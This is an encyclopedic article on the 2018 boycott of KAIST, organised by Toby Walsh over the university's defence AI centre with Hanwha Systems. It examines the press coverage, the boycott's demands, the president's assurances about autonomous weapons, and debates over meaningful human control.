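# Toby Walsh and the 2018 researcher boycott of KAIST over autonomous weapons

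## The defence AI centre at KAIST and why it raised alarm

In April 2018, more than 50 artificial intelligence (AI) researchers from 30 countries said they would no longer work with KAIST, a leading South Korean university. Their organiser, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, objected to a military AI research centre that KAIST had opened that February with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, publicly denied any intention to build autonomous weapons. The researchers called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it became public.

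KAIST, once short for Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, is a state-run science and technology university in Daejeon. It had 60 professors working in AI, according to the notes to Walsh and colleagues' *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), which announced the boycott.

Walsh, a professor of AI, had by then spent nearly three years organising colleagues against autonomous weapons. In July 2015 he and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, presented an open letter on the subject at a large AI conference in Buenos Aires (Tegmark, 2015, *Open letter on AI weapons*). The signatories asked for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots (2015), a coalition of campaign groups, reproduced the letter with a later tally of 2,981 AI and robotics researchers and 17,190 other people.

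A second letter, from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, followed in August 2017. Walsh released it at the same conference, held that year in Melbourne, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), a reprint of his university's press release. In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders implore governments "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers" but never use the stronger word "ban", which comes from the press release. Fortune (2017) noted the difference at the time. In April 2018, Times Higher Education reported in *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears* (2018) that the founders had demanded an outright ban.

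An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system" and campaigners call it a "killer robot". The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of armed quadcopters that hunt down people who meet set criteria. It excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because humans make all the targeting decisions for them. Under this definition, a missile that steers itself for hundreds of kilometres is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose its target.

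Both the 2015 letter and the boycott letter invoke the standard of meaningful human control, under which people, not machines, keep real control over the choice of targets and the use of force. Neither letter defines the standard further, and its exact content is disputed. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) explains a distinction that shows where the difficulty lies. With a human "in the loop", the machine finds a target and waits for an operator's command to fire. With a human "on the loop", it can fire unprompted, but an operator watches and can switch it off. Someone who demands meaningful human control would presumably reject a weapon with nobody watching, but it is much less obvious whether an off switch is enough.

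Governments were discussing these questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The member states had agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks. They cancelled the first meeting, due in August 2017, because a few states had not paid their contributions, and met that November instead. The next session was to open on 9 April 2018. By then 22 countries had called for a pre-emptive ban, but the convention works by consensus, so a minority of states can hold up the rest. In November 2026 the talks ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, after Russia blocked one. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the 128 countries involved would keep talking until 2028.

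### The centre and its four projects

The partners named their venture the Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Shin and Chang Si-kweon, the chief executive of Hanwha Systems, attended the opening ceremony at KAIST on 20 February 2018. In Jun Ji-hye's Korea Times article *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, a public relations official at the company said that 25 KAIST researchers would take part and that Hanwha Systems would send its own people as each subject required.

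There were four projects. New Atlas, in *South Korea establishes research center to develop autonomous weapons*, took its list from KAIST:

- AI-based command and decision systems
- navigation algorithms for very large unmanned undersea vehicles
- an AI-based training system for aircraft
- technology for tracking and recognising objects

The Hanwha official listed the same four projects for Jun in slightly different words, and said the goal was to finish them by the end of the year. Ten months is very little time to develop four pieces of military equipment, so the partners probably meant algorithms or demonstrators.

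None of the four projects, as described, is a weapon, but from the researchers' point of view they could still be harmful. Software that recognises and follows an object does much of what an autonomous weapon must do to select a target, though it could also be used in a surveillance camera. A command and decision system might advise an officer or, in a later version, replace one. The undersea vehicle could carry torpedoes or sonar, and neither partner specified which. Only the training system is hard to connect with the choice of targets. Walsh wanted to know whether a human would make the decision to attack, and he could not have learned that from one-line project titles.

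The centre's start date is also unclear. KAIST's *History of Institute for Security Convergence*, a chronology of its defence research institute, dates both the agreement with Hanwha Systems and the creation of a "Hanwha Systems-KAIST AI Defense Research Center" to 18 October 2017. Its entry for 20 February 2018 concerns a different company, LIG Nex1, and a different centre. But a photograph from that day shows Shin and Chang applauding at the Hanwha centre's opening, so that ceremony did take place.

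The two English names most likely refer to a single centre, with an agreement in October and an opening ceremony in February. The partner and subject are the same, and KAIST's chronology lists only one Hanwha centre. But KAIST does not connect the two names there, so this remains a guess. If it is right, KAIST and Hanwha Systems had been partners for four months before researchers abroad objected, and press coverage of the opening brought the centre to their notice.

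### What the Korea Times wrote and how people read it

Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* traces the affair to the February article in the Korea Times. Several people later read claims into the article that Jun had not written.

Jun began by reporting that Hanwha Systems and KAIST had launched a project to develop AI for military weapons, "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Three paragraphs later, Jun defined AI arms as weapons "which would search for and eliminate targets without human control" and described them as the third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. Jun gave as examples a missile that adjusts its own speed and altitude and detects enemy radar in flight, AI-equipped unmanned submarines, and armed quadcopters, and only then reported the four projects listed by the Hanwha official. The definition and examples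 are about AI weapons in general. Only the submarine example has a counterpart on the official's list, and that project is about navigation.

Jun almost certainly took the definition from the 2015 open letter, so the researchers were reading a paraphrase of their own warning alongside KAIST's name. Walsh and his co-signatories had written in the letter about quadcopters that "search for and eliminate people" and a third revolution in warfare after gunpowder and nuclear arms, and Jun quoted other passages from it further down. Jun also loosened the definition, since a missile that manages its own flight is an autonomous weapon in the letter's sense only if it also chooses what to hit.

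The boycott letter handled Jun's article fairly. Its signatories quoted the opening sentence and made clear that they were relying on a report. Their press release ending the boycott, as reproduced in Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, joins Jun's opening to Jun's definition. The result is a sentence that does not appear in the article, in which KAIST enters the global competition "by developing weapons" that search for and eliminate targets without human control.

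Journalists similarly combined separate claims. Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, wrote in Fortune that, according to local news, the project was due to produce software for armed quadcopters, unmanned submarines and missiles with AI before 2019. This applied the official's deadline to the reporter's examples. Times Higher Education, in *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018), also said that Korean media had attributed the submarine and quadcopter projects to the centre. New Atlas used "autonomous weapons" in its headline even though it had KAIST's own list.

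Walsh told Times Higher Education that he "had been advised" of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre, including a submarine, but did not say who had advised him. Both details fit the published list, so he may well have been describing the same four projects in more alarming terms, though he could have had a separate source. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, another signatory, was more careful, telling Hsu that KAIST was making a deal "for potentially developing 'killer robots'".

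The boycott letter rests on the phrase about joining a global competition in autonomous arms. Jun's February article used the phrase without quotation marks or attribution. In April, Park, another reporter at the same paper, wrote in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the partners themselves had announced in a press release at the opening that they were joining that competition. If Park is right, the researchers were reacting to something close to an admission, but if Park was only paraphrasing Jun's article from memory, they were reacting to a journalist's interpretation.

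The evidence does not settle whether either partner ever announced a plan for weapons that choose their own targets. Park does not quote the release. New Atlas, working from KAIST's announcement, listed the four projects but reported no boast about autonomous arms. This counts a little against Park's version, though Hanwha Systems may have issued its own text. KAIST later removed its news item about the opening from its website, and Park could not establish why. Park does quote the company's Chang, who had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". The centre's military purpose is therefore beyond doubt, as is the company's interest in putting the results into weapons.

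### Hanwha's record

Walsh was also suspicious of KAIST's choice of partner, which he told Times Higher Education posed "serious warning signs". He and his co-signatories claimed that the company built cluster munitions, that Norway had barred it from its state investment fund for doing so, and that it built a fully autonomous sentry gun. Each claim has some basis in fact, but the facts concern other companies in the Hanwha group.

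Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter many small bomblets over an area. An international convention prohibits them, but South Korea has not joined it. In the notes to the boycott letter, Walsh and colleagues attributed the munitions to "Hanwha", after a sentence about the group as a whole. The closing press release named Hanwha Systems as the maker, although a Hanwha Systems spokesman had already said in Park's article that Hanwha Corporation, the group's holding company, made them.

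Norwegian documents support the spokesman. The Council on Ethics, which advises on what Norway's Government Pension Fund Global should not own, examined Hanwha Corporation in 2007 and had the fund's manager write to it. According to the Council's *Recommendation* (2007), Hanwha Corporation acknowledged in its reply that it made two kinds of rocket munition that "can be classified as cluster/cargo munitions" and had made a cluster bomb in the past, but said it had supplied its munitions only to the Korean government. Norway announced the exclusion of Hanwha Corporation on 11 January 2008 in the Ministry of Finance's *One producer of cluster munitions and two producers of nuclear weapons excluded* (2008).

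Norway could hardly have been judging KAIST's partner, Hanwha Systems, when it excluded Hanwha Corporation, because the partner was not yet part of the group. According to the company profile by Hanwha Systems (2024), the business was part of Samsung Electronics from 1991, later became Samsung Thales, joined Hanwha in 2015 and took its present name in 2016. But the exclusion was still in force during the boycott. The Council on Ethics proposed lifting it in May 2021, in *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021), after Hanwha Corporation had sold its cluster munitions business at the end of 2020. So in April 2018 KAIST was working with a company whose parent group made cluster munitions. That is a fair reason to distrust the group's scruples, but it is not evidence of what the centre's algorithms were for.

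The SGR-A1 is a stationary sentry robot for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, with cameras, heat and motion detectors, pattern-recognition software and a machine gun. The closing press release called it "a fully autonomous weapon" and named Hanwha Systems as its builder. But Samsung Techwin developed it for the South Korean government, as Kumagai (2007) reported in *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone*. Samsung Techwin later joined the Hanwha group as Hanwha Techwin, the name used in Shephard Media's *Unmanned tech to patrol DMZ*, but Hanwha Techwin and Hanwha Systems are different companies.

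Sources conflict on whether the gun can fire without human approval. Velez-Green lists several that say it has an autonomous mode, under a supervisor who can intervene, including a university study for the US Office of Naval Research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news organisations. He also cites the head of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human". Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot can make the decision itself, but the word "should" is weak evidence for that. Samsung Techwin denied any such mode, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Velez-Green concludes that outsiders cannot be sure, and that neither the company nor the government could risk admitting to an autonomous mode if there were one.

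Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns for a ban and had no motive to play down the SGR-A1's autonomy, called the robot a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon, describing it as a weapon that fires when a human gives the command. If the disputed mode exists, the robot can select and attack targets by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon even if a human supervises it. The researchers' press release presented this autonomy as fact when it was an open question, and attributed the robot to the wrong Hanwha company.

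## How Walsh organised the boycott and what it demanded

Stuart Russell told Hsu that Walsh began by writing privately to KAIST's president, in a personal capacity, in early March 2018, after someone alerted him to the Korea Times article. Only later remarks suggest what the letter said. Walsh told Times Higher Education that he had been seeking clarity about the centre's activities, and he said in a statement quoted by New Atlas that he and his colleagues had asked for assurances about its goals.

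The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) also sent a letter, on 5 March. Its coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, addressed it to South Korea's foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, and copied it to Shin. She had read KAIST's announcement of the centre and named two of its projects, the command and decision systems and the object tracking. She asked for clarification about "the weaponization of these systems" and about reports that the centre intended to develop fully autonomous weapons. Wareham attributed that intention to "reports" rather than to the announcement, which is slight further evidence that KAIST had not advertised any such plan.

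Most of Wareham's requests were for the government. She reminded the minister that South Korean diplomats had told the UN talks in 2015 that they were "wary" of weapons that remove meaningful human control. She asked the government to discuss the centre at the April session in Geneva and to explain how it would keep human control over identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and over individual attacks. She also suggested a national law against developing fully autonomous weapons, and work towards a treaty. She specified what humans should control more precisely than the boycott letter did. KAIST was almost certainly familiar with the subject, since Wareham noted that one of its representatives had given a presentation at the UN talks in 2016.

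As far as Russell knew, neither Walsh nor the Campaign received a reply. Shin's silence towards the Campaign is easy to excuse, because he was only copied in on questions to a minister, but Walsh had written to him directly. Walsh waited two weeks, then proposed a boycott and asked colleagues to sign, which probably left him about two weeks to collect signatures. It is not clear whether he warned Shin about the boycott beforehand.

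Russell separately wrote to Steve Kang, a former president of KAIST, to find out more about the work with Hanwha Systems. Kang apparently knew nothing about the contract, which KAIST had signed after he left office.

The researchers published their letter to Shin on Wednesday 4 April, five days before the UN talks resumed. Walsh, who was about to travel to Geneva at the invitation of Human Rights Watch, told Defence Connect he hoped the boycott would "add urgency to the discussions". He also told any other university planning a similar laboratory to reconsider.

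### What the signatories refused and what they wanted

The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* is three paragraphs long, followed by the signatures and some background notes. The signatories declared that they would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST". For example, they would not visit the university, host visitors from it, or contribute to any research project involving it, which could include projects where KAIST was only one of many partners. They did not say whether they would still review papers by KAIST researchers or meet them at conferences elsewhere.

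The boycott therefore targeted much more than the centre. A KAIST doctoral student hoping to spend a term in Bengio's laboratory would have lost the chance, whatever their research topic. In practice, the boycott would mainly have affected KAIST's AI and robotics researchers, since the signatories were most likely to work with them.

The demand was small compared with the target. The boycott would last until KAIST's president gave assurances that the centre "will not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". The signatories did not ask Shin to close the centre, break with Hanwha Systems, give up military research, show them the contract or let them inspect the work. They urged KAIST to work "instead" on uses of AI that improve human lives, but did not make this a condition. Shin could satisfy them with a statement and continue working with Hanwha Systems, and Park reported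 on the boycott's second day that KAIST intended to do so.

A demand like this is likely to settle a dispute quickly, because the other side has to give up so little. Its weakness is that Shin could sincerely promise "meaningful human control" and mean only a supervisor with an off switch, which some signatories would probably have rejected.

The signatories mostly repeated the argument Walsh and Russell had made in 2015. They warned that autonomous weapons would let armies fight faster and on a larger scale, that despots and terrorists could turn them on civilians, and that KAIST was helping to "accelerate the arms race". They also cited governments' ban on blinding lasers, a precedent the 2015 letter had mentioned, and wrote that "we can simply decide not to develop" autonomous weapons either.

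The laser ban dates from 1995 and is part of the same UN convention as the Geneva talks. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to the convention's delegates, had already proposed the ban as a model for prohibiting killer robots. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, agreed that autonomous weapons needed new regulation but objected that campaigners had overlooked crucial distinctions between the two cases.

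At least two differences matter for a university. The 1995 ban covers the use and transfer of blinding lasers, not their development, so the signatories were asking more of KAIST than governments had asked of themselves. A blinding laser is also easier to recognise as a weapon than tracking software is. Walsh said on a Future of Life Institute podcast a few months later that much the same algorithms let a driverless car track and avoid pedestrians and let a drone track and kill combatants, and that it takes only "a very small change" to turn one into the other. If so, a laboratory that works on object tracking cannot "simply decide" to stay clear of autonomous weapons, because it also has to control what its partner does with the software.

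### Who signed

The posted list has 57 names from 30 countries and territories, with Hong Kong and Taiwan listed separately from China. Cuthbertson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence researchers boycott South Korean university*, also reported 57 signatories the day after publication. But the press release that ended the boycott, which Conn reproduced, gives the number as 56, as does Times Higher Education. Walsh may have left himself out of the count, or somebody may have miscounted. A withdrawal is less likely, because both posted copies of the list still have all 57 names.

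The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as Russell, Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI Lab and Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge. Several signatories ran research institutes, and Benjamin Wah was provost of the Chinese University of Hong Kong. The pledge bound only the people who signed it, though news reports that listed their universities could give the impression that Cambridge or Berkeley was cutting ties with KAIST. Walsh posted the letter with a notice that it was not his university's official position.

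No signatory worked at a South Korean institution. Whether Walsh asked anyone there is unknown, but a South Korean academic would have risked far more by boycotting one of the country's leading universities than someone in Iceland or Brazil. On the podcast, Walsh described a similar difficulty in China, where researchers sympathised in private but might end their careers by speaking out. Even so, Zhi-Hua Zhou of Nanjing University signed the KAIST letter. Walsh had named the United States, China, Russia and the UK as countries developing prototype weapons, and of these only Russia had no signatory.

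### Why the threat could work

It is hard to say how much damage the boycott would have done. Gulf Times reported in *Researchers to boycott South Korean university* that it was unclear how many academic exchanges the boycott would derail. The signatories published no list of the visits or projects they were giving up.

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) offers two explanations for the successes of AI researchers who organise politically. The KAIST boycott is one of his examples, but he gives it only a few sentences, so most of the application to KAIST here extends his analysis.

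One explanation is bargaining power, which Belfield says depends on being able to make disagreement damaging for the other side while withstanding or avoiding the damage oneself. AI specialists were scarce, expensive and hard to replace in those years. Belfield draws a parallel with Google, where 3,000 employees signed an open letter in April 2018 against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project, and the company announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

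Belfield took this model from research on workers and management, and he calls it "directly relevant to employees". The KAIST signatories were outsiders, so they could not stop work at the university, and KAIST could keep teaching and publishing without them. They were also few. The 57 signatories were about one in 400 of the world's specialists, even on the lowest estimate Belfield cites, 22,400. The model still applies in that KAIST had more to lose than each signatory did. Each signatory was giving up one possible partner among many, while KAIST stood to lose dozens of well-known ones at once and had no way to replace Hinton's goodwill.

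Belfield also observes that companies selling to the public are more exposed to public opinion than companies with a few large clients. KAIST and Hanwha Systems may differ in a similar way. A university that wants foreign students, visitors and co-authors has to care what foreign professors think of it, while an arms company selling mainly to governments has much less reason to. That would make KAIST the better target, even though Walsh had serious complaints about Hanwha.

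Belfield's other explanation is that the researchers formed an epistemic community, political scientists' term for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about how their field works and a common policy aim. He argues that such a network is more persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, when its members can reach decision-makers, and when they are more united than their opponents. These conditions fit the KAIST case fairly well. Few people outside the field could judge what "AI-based object tracking" might become, and KAIST could not easily dismiss Hinton and Russell as ignorant of the technology. The researchers had also shown their agreement publicly since 2015.

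The experts' standing had achieved less with governments. Belfield concedes that they had put autonomous weapons on the international agenda without securing a ban, and that they lacked data on the harm done by weapons not yet deployed. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who appeared on the same podcast as Walsh, doubted that public pressure would influence states while the weapons were still hypothetical. KAIST was easier to persuade than a state because the signatories had something it wanted and were asking only for a promise.

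Belfield thought the future of this kind of activism depended on whether AI talent stayed scarce and researchers stayed united. He expected universities to train many more specialists, which would weaken each one's bargaining power unless demand grew as fast. He also thought a larger field, whose members had not spent years at the same small conferences, might be less cohesive. For a boycott by eminent outsiders, cohesion probably matters more than scarcity, since a university can ignore a few famous critics if others of equal standing are willing to visit.

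### The objection that it went too far

Roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology told the journal Science that it was "a bit extreme" to boycott an entire university over research at a single laboratory, according to Crowder (2018) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Crowder granted that Arkin might have a point, but argued that the UN talks would probably achieve little and that perhaps only extreme actions could slow the development of killer robots.

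This does not really answer Arkin, whose complaint was about fairness to everyone else at KAIST. A better reply is that a narrower boycott would have put little pressure on KAIST. The centre had been open for six weeks and was doing military work with a South Korean arms company, so the signatories probably had no collaborations with it to withdraw. Shin had also attended its opening, and he was the one who could commit the university. But the researchers threatened people with no part in the project after only a newspaper article and a few weeks without a reply. They could have written to Shin again, with a deadline, before involving the rest of his staff.

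Russell shared some of this unease. He told Hsu that he normally has "misgivings" about boycotts, but thought this one "appropriate" because AI researchers had already shown broad public agreement against autonomous weapons. That agreement is a good reason to think the signatories represented other researchers' views too, but it does not show that all of KAIST was a fair target. Many people who signed the 2015 letter had also only backed a call for a ban, not a boycott of colleagues.

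Russell also compared AI researchers to doctors, who have a strict policy against taking part in executions. The comparison supports refusing to build the weapons more than it supports the boycott, because a doctor who refuses to take part in an execution does not usually shun every colleague at a hospital where someone else has agreed to.

Bengio argued more from consequences. He told Hsu that machines do not understand moral values, so a human should be involved "in a significant way" whenever lives or dignity are at stake. He thought research boycotts were worth trying even if they sometimes fail, because they teach the public, governments and organisations about the moral side of AI. Walsh also wanted to protect the field's reputation, because he feared that people who saw AI used against civilians would turn against the whole technology, as he believed they had turned against genetically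 modified crops.

Arkin was right that the boycott was broad, and neither Russell nor Bengio directly defended that. The best defence is that it demanded little, since Shin could end the threat to the whole university by ruling out a kind of weapon that he said KAIST had never intended to build.

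## What KAIST's president promised and why the boycott ended

KAIST had not answered Walsh's private letter for about a month, but it responded to the boycott within a day. Walsh and his co-signatories planned to release their open letter on Wednesday 4 April. When Times Higher Education contacted the university about the letter, KAIST "vehemently denied" any intention to work on autonomous weapons. The magazine's article that day included a statement from Shin, who was "saddened" by the threatened boycott. He may well have first heard of the boycott from a journalist.

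Sources differ slightly on the timing. According to the Taipei Times, KAIST responded "within hours", but *Korea's KAIST rebuts global boycott* (Sohn, 2018) dates the public statement to Thursday, and Walsh also said the assurances came the day after the announcement. Daejeon is eight hours ahead of London in April, so a reply sent on Wednesday afternoon, London time, could have been dated Thursday in South Korea. KAIST may also have answered the magazine first and issued the text to the Korean press the next morning.

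Shin also wrote to the signatories directly. KAIST told Sohn that it had emailed them its position and that some had thanked it for the clarification. This probably made the boycott harder to sustain, since researchers who had thanked KAIST were unlikely to keep boycotting it.

Walsh responded cautiously at first. He told Times Higher Education on Wednesday that KAIST had left "some questions unanswered" and that he would consult his co-signatories. Meyer reported on Thursday that Walsh had told CNN he still had "a few question marks" but that KAIST had broadly "responded appropriately". According to the Taipei Times, he also credited KAIST with "two significant concessions": promises not to develop autonomous weapons and to ensure meaningful human control. A KAIST spokesman told Park on Thursday that Walsh had replied to Shin's letter without confirming whether he would stop the boycott.

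The researchers ended the boycott on Monday 9 April. In the press release that Conn reproduced, they cited KAIST's "swift and clear commitment" and said the 56 signatories had "rescinded the action". Sohn's *AI experts call off boycott of KAIST* reports that KAIST announced the withdrawal the same day. TechCentral.ie's *Killer robot boycott ends* dates the researchers' statement to Tuesday, which is probably a mistake, because KAIST was already repeating the statement's wording on Monday.

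What changed between Wednesday and Monday is unclear. The press release quotes only promises from Shin's first statement, so KAIST did not win over the signatories with a new public concession. Walsh may have received a private answer to his questions. More likely, he was nearly satisfied by Thursday and needed a few days to hear from 56 people in 30 countries. It is unknown how he consulted them or whether anyone objected.

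### Whether the boycott ever took effect

Some reports describe a boycott in progress, and others describe one that was only threatened or planned. Conn wrote on 4 April that researchers "are boycotting" KAIST. Times Higher Education wrote that they had "threatened" to do so, Hsu called the boycott "proposed", and Sohn wrote that the researchers had called off their "plans".

The signatories' words support Conn's version. They declared that they would boycott KAIST until its president gave assurances, so the boycott began when they published the letter. When they ended it, they said they would "once again" visit KAIST and host its researchers, which implies that they had stopped. But the boycott lasted only five days, including a weekend, which left very little time to refuse an invitation or leave a project. Neither the signatories nor KAIST named any visit or collaboration that it had stopped.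 The boycott was formally in force, but KAIST was responding to the publicity and the prospect of losing partners rather than to any loss it had already suffered.

### The assurances, clause by clause

Shin began by denying that KAIST had any "intention to engage in development of lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". This describes KAIST's intentions in April 2018, which it could later change without breaking its word. The denial also refers to whole weapons systems, so a laboratory that wrote only the navigation or tracking software for such a system could truthfully say that it was not developing one.

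The word "lethal" might narrow the denial further, so that it would not cover a weapon that attacks only radar stations, for instance. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word in the UN talks' working description in 2025, according to the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). But Shin was probably just using the UN's term, since he added the campaigners' term, "killer robots", straight after it.

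He then made a much stronger commitment about the future, saying that KAIST "will not conduct any research activities counter to human dignity", including work on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". This was more than the signatories had demanded. They had asked only about development at the centre, while his promise covered both research and development across the whole university.

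Shin took the phrase about autonomous weapons word for word from the boycott letter, so the signatories could hardly reject it. But neither he nor they had explained what "meaningful human control" meant, and his promise left KAIST free to work on autonomous weapons that have it. His reference to "human dignity" sounds broader, but autonomous weapons were the only example he gave.

Shin also said that the centre's research activities "do not target individual attacks", which is hard to interpret. He may have meant that the centre was not designing anything to attack individual people, or that its software would not be used to carry out particular attacks. The statement could also be a garbled reply to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, whose March letter had mentioned individual attacks. Whatever he meant, the statement describes the centre's current research and adds little to the commitment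 about human control.

Shin then said the centre aimed to develop algorithms for "efficient logistical systems", unmanned navigation and aviation training. The last two correspond to projects among the four announced in February, although Shin did not mention that the navigation was for very large undersea vehicles. Logistics was not on the February list, but it might be a milder name for the command and decision systems, or one use of them. Shin did not mention the remaining project, object tracking.

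The two projects he left out or renamed were the most closely related to choosing targets, and the Campaign had asked about both by name. He seems to have been careful about how he presented the work, but KAIST does not seem to have dropped either project. The Taipei Times attributed all four projects to the university in its report on the boycott, and Park listed them as the centre's current tasks.

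Shin added that KAIST would be responsible for "educating the researchers and providing consultation". If so, Hanwha Systems would presumably do much of the engineering, and Shin had promised nothing on the company's behalf.

### The unmanned submarine

Shin's assurances did not rule out all work on the undersea project. Navigation software for an undersea vehicle estimates the vehicle's position, since satellite signals do not reach it underwater, then plots a course and steers around obstacles. It does not choose targets. KAIST could help build an unarmed vehicle with this software, to survey the seabed or carry supplies, without breaking Shin's promise.

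Suppose the navy then arms the vehicle with torpedoes. If it reports a ship and fires only when an officer gives the order, a human has selected the target, so the vehicle is not an autonomous weapon, even if it steers itself. If it can classify a sonar contact as an enemy ship and fire without an order, it is an autonomous weapon. It would then fall under Shin's promise unless a person still had meaningful control over the attack. Someone would have to add target recognition and a connection to the torpedo tubes, but KAIST's navigation code might not change.

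Walsh told reporters it was unclear how such control could be established when the submarine was underwater and unable to communicate, according to the Taipei Times. Seawater blocks most radio signals, and messages sent by sound are slow and limited in range. An officer "in the loop" may therefore be unable to send the command to fire, and an officer "on the loop" may be unable to switch the submarine off. The submarine could surface to get permission to fire, but it would risk giving away its position and losing the target. The remaining option is for an officer to exercise control before launch, by restricting the submarine to a particular area, period and type of target ship.

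Whether such limits are enough depends on how human control is defined. Pakistan proposed a definition at the UN talks in 2025, which Oh (2026) explained in the South Korean weekly *Hankyoreh21*. Under this proposal, human judgement means deciding, for example, whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. Human control means being able to act on those judgements by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Setting the area, duration and type of target in advance also counts as control. But an officer who has lost contact with a submerged vehicle can no longer stop or redirect it, so even with a fairly detailed definition, people could disagree about whether the submarine is under human control.

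Walsh's doubt applies only if somebody arms the vehicle and lets it attack while out of contact. Neither partner had announced such a plan, so the doubt does not show that KAIST was about to break its promise. But good navigation would allow a vehicle to operate out of contact for long periods. KAIST could have supplied the algorithm, kept to the wording of Shin's promise, and had no say in whether Hanwha Systems later put it into an armed submarine.

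Object tracking raises the same problem more directly, because the same algorithm could be used with different degrees of human control. If an operator picks out a truck on a screen and the software only keeps a gun pointed at it, a person has chosen the target. If the software proposes targets and the operator approves each one, human control depends on whether the operator has enough time and information to refuse. If the software sends its choices straight to the gun, the weapon is autonomous.

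### What KAIST did not concede

KAIST kept Hanwha Systems as its partner. Park reported that KAIST also said it would not stop its research on defence technologies. It had signed an agreement with the South Korean army in March on advanced combat development systems. Shin did not offer to cancel any of the four projects or to restrict what Hanwha Systems could do with the results.

The two sides did not publicly agree on any inspection or reporting. Nobody outside KAIST gained the right to see the contract, and Shin did not name a person or committee to judge whether a project complied. The signatories had not asked for any of these measures.

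KAIST had also deleted its February announcement of the centre's opening by 5 April, when McCall (2018) called it a "since-deleted post" in *AI Researchers Sign Open Letter Calling For Boycott Of South Korean University*. KAIST may have wanted to hide the projects or simply to remove a text that had caused it trouble. Either way, the deletion made the promise harder to check, because outsiders had to rely on press reports to compare Shin's description with the original list.

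Some people soon credited KAIST with a broader promise than Shin had made. Sohn wrote that the researchers withdrew after KAIST gave a clear assurance that "AI-based weapons would not be developed". Walsh did not read the promise that way. In a statement quoted by New Atlas, he welcomed KAIST's commitment to human control of "any AI-based weapon that will be developed". He did not object to all military AI, and called clearing minefields a perfect job for a robot.

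Walsh said that KAIST had agreed "to follow international norms by ensuring meaningful human control", which was more than Shin had promised. Shin had said only that KAIST would not do certain research, not that it would ensure human control over any weapon that resulted from its work. There was also no agreed norm to follow, because governments were still discussing what "meaningful human control" meant.

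Governments had not settled the question by the end of 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) reports that in September the expert group at the UN talks agreed to characterise a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". But Oh reported that the group dropped several safeguards from its draft, including a rule against substantially changing a weapon's targets or mission without a human's approval. In November governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that its content and legal status remain undecided.

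### Two verdicts

"Our action was an overnight success", Walsh said in a statement quoted by New Atlas. He said he had spent a month seeking assurances in private, but it took only a day to get them in public. This is a fair account of how KAIST responded to pressure, since the signatories had set one condition and Shin met it almost word for word.

Russell was more reserved, telling Hsu, "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for". He added that many signatories thought they would need to monitor KAIST's work to see whether Shin's declaration "has meaning". Bengio was also satisfied only for now.

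Russell assessed the promise better, because he treated it as a commitment KAIST still had to keep. But he was probably too pessimistic about what the researchers could have obtained. Shin gave them their exact wording within a day, so he might also have agreed to define human control, or to explain publicly how it would work on a submerged vehicle. Either would have been a much smaller concession than giving up the contract, and would have given the signatories something specific to watch for. Without that, they could judge the university's work only from what it and Hanwha Systems chose to publish.

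## What KAIST did after the boycott

By June 2018, two months after the boycott ended, KAIST had set up an ethics subcommittee on AI and invited Walsh to speak on its campus. Jun mentioned the boycott when reporting this in *KAIST launches ethics subcommittee on AI*, but quoted no one at KAIST who linked it to either step. The boycott probably had some influence, but a KAIST research group working on software that infers human emotions had been studying the ethics of AI since December 2016.

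The subcommittee was meant to study questions such as how people can stay in control of intelligent machines. It belonged to the KAIST Institute for Artificial Intelligence, one of six institutes in a larger research organisation that did not include KAIST's defence research institute. Jun did not mention any power to approve or stop projects, and there is no known record of the subcommittee writing rules or reviewing a defence project. Its members may have influenced colleagues informally, but KAIST does not seem to have asked them to check whether it was keeping Shin's promise.

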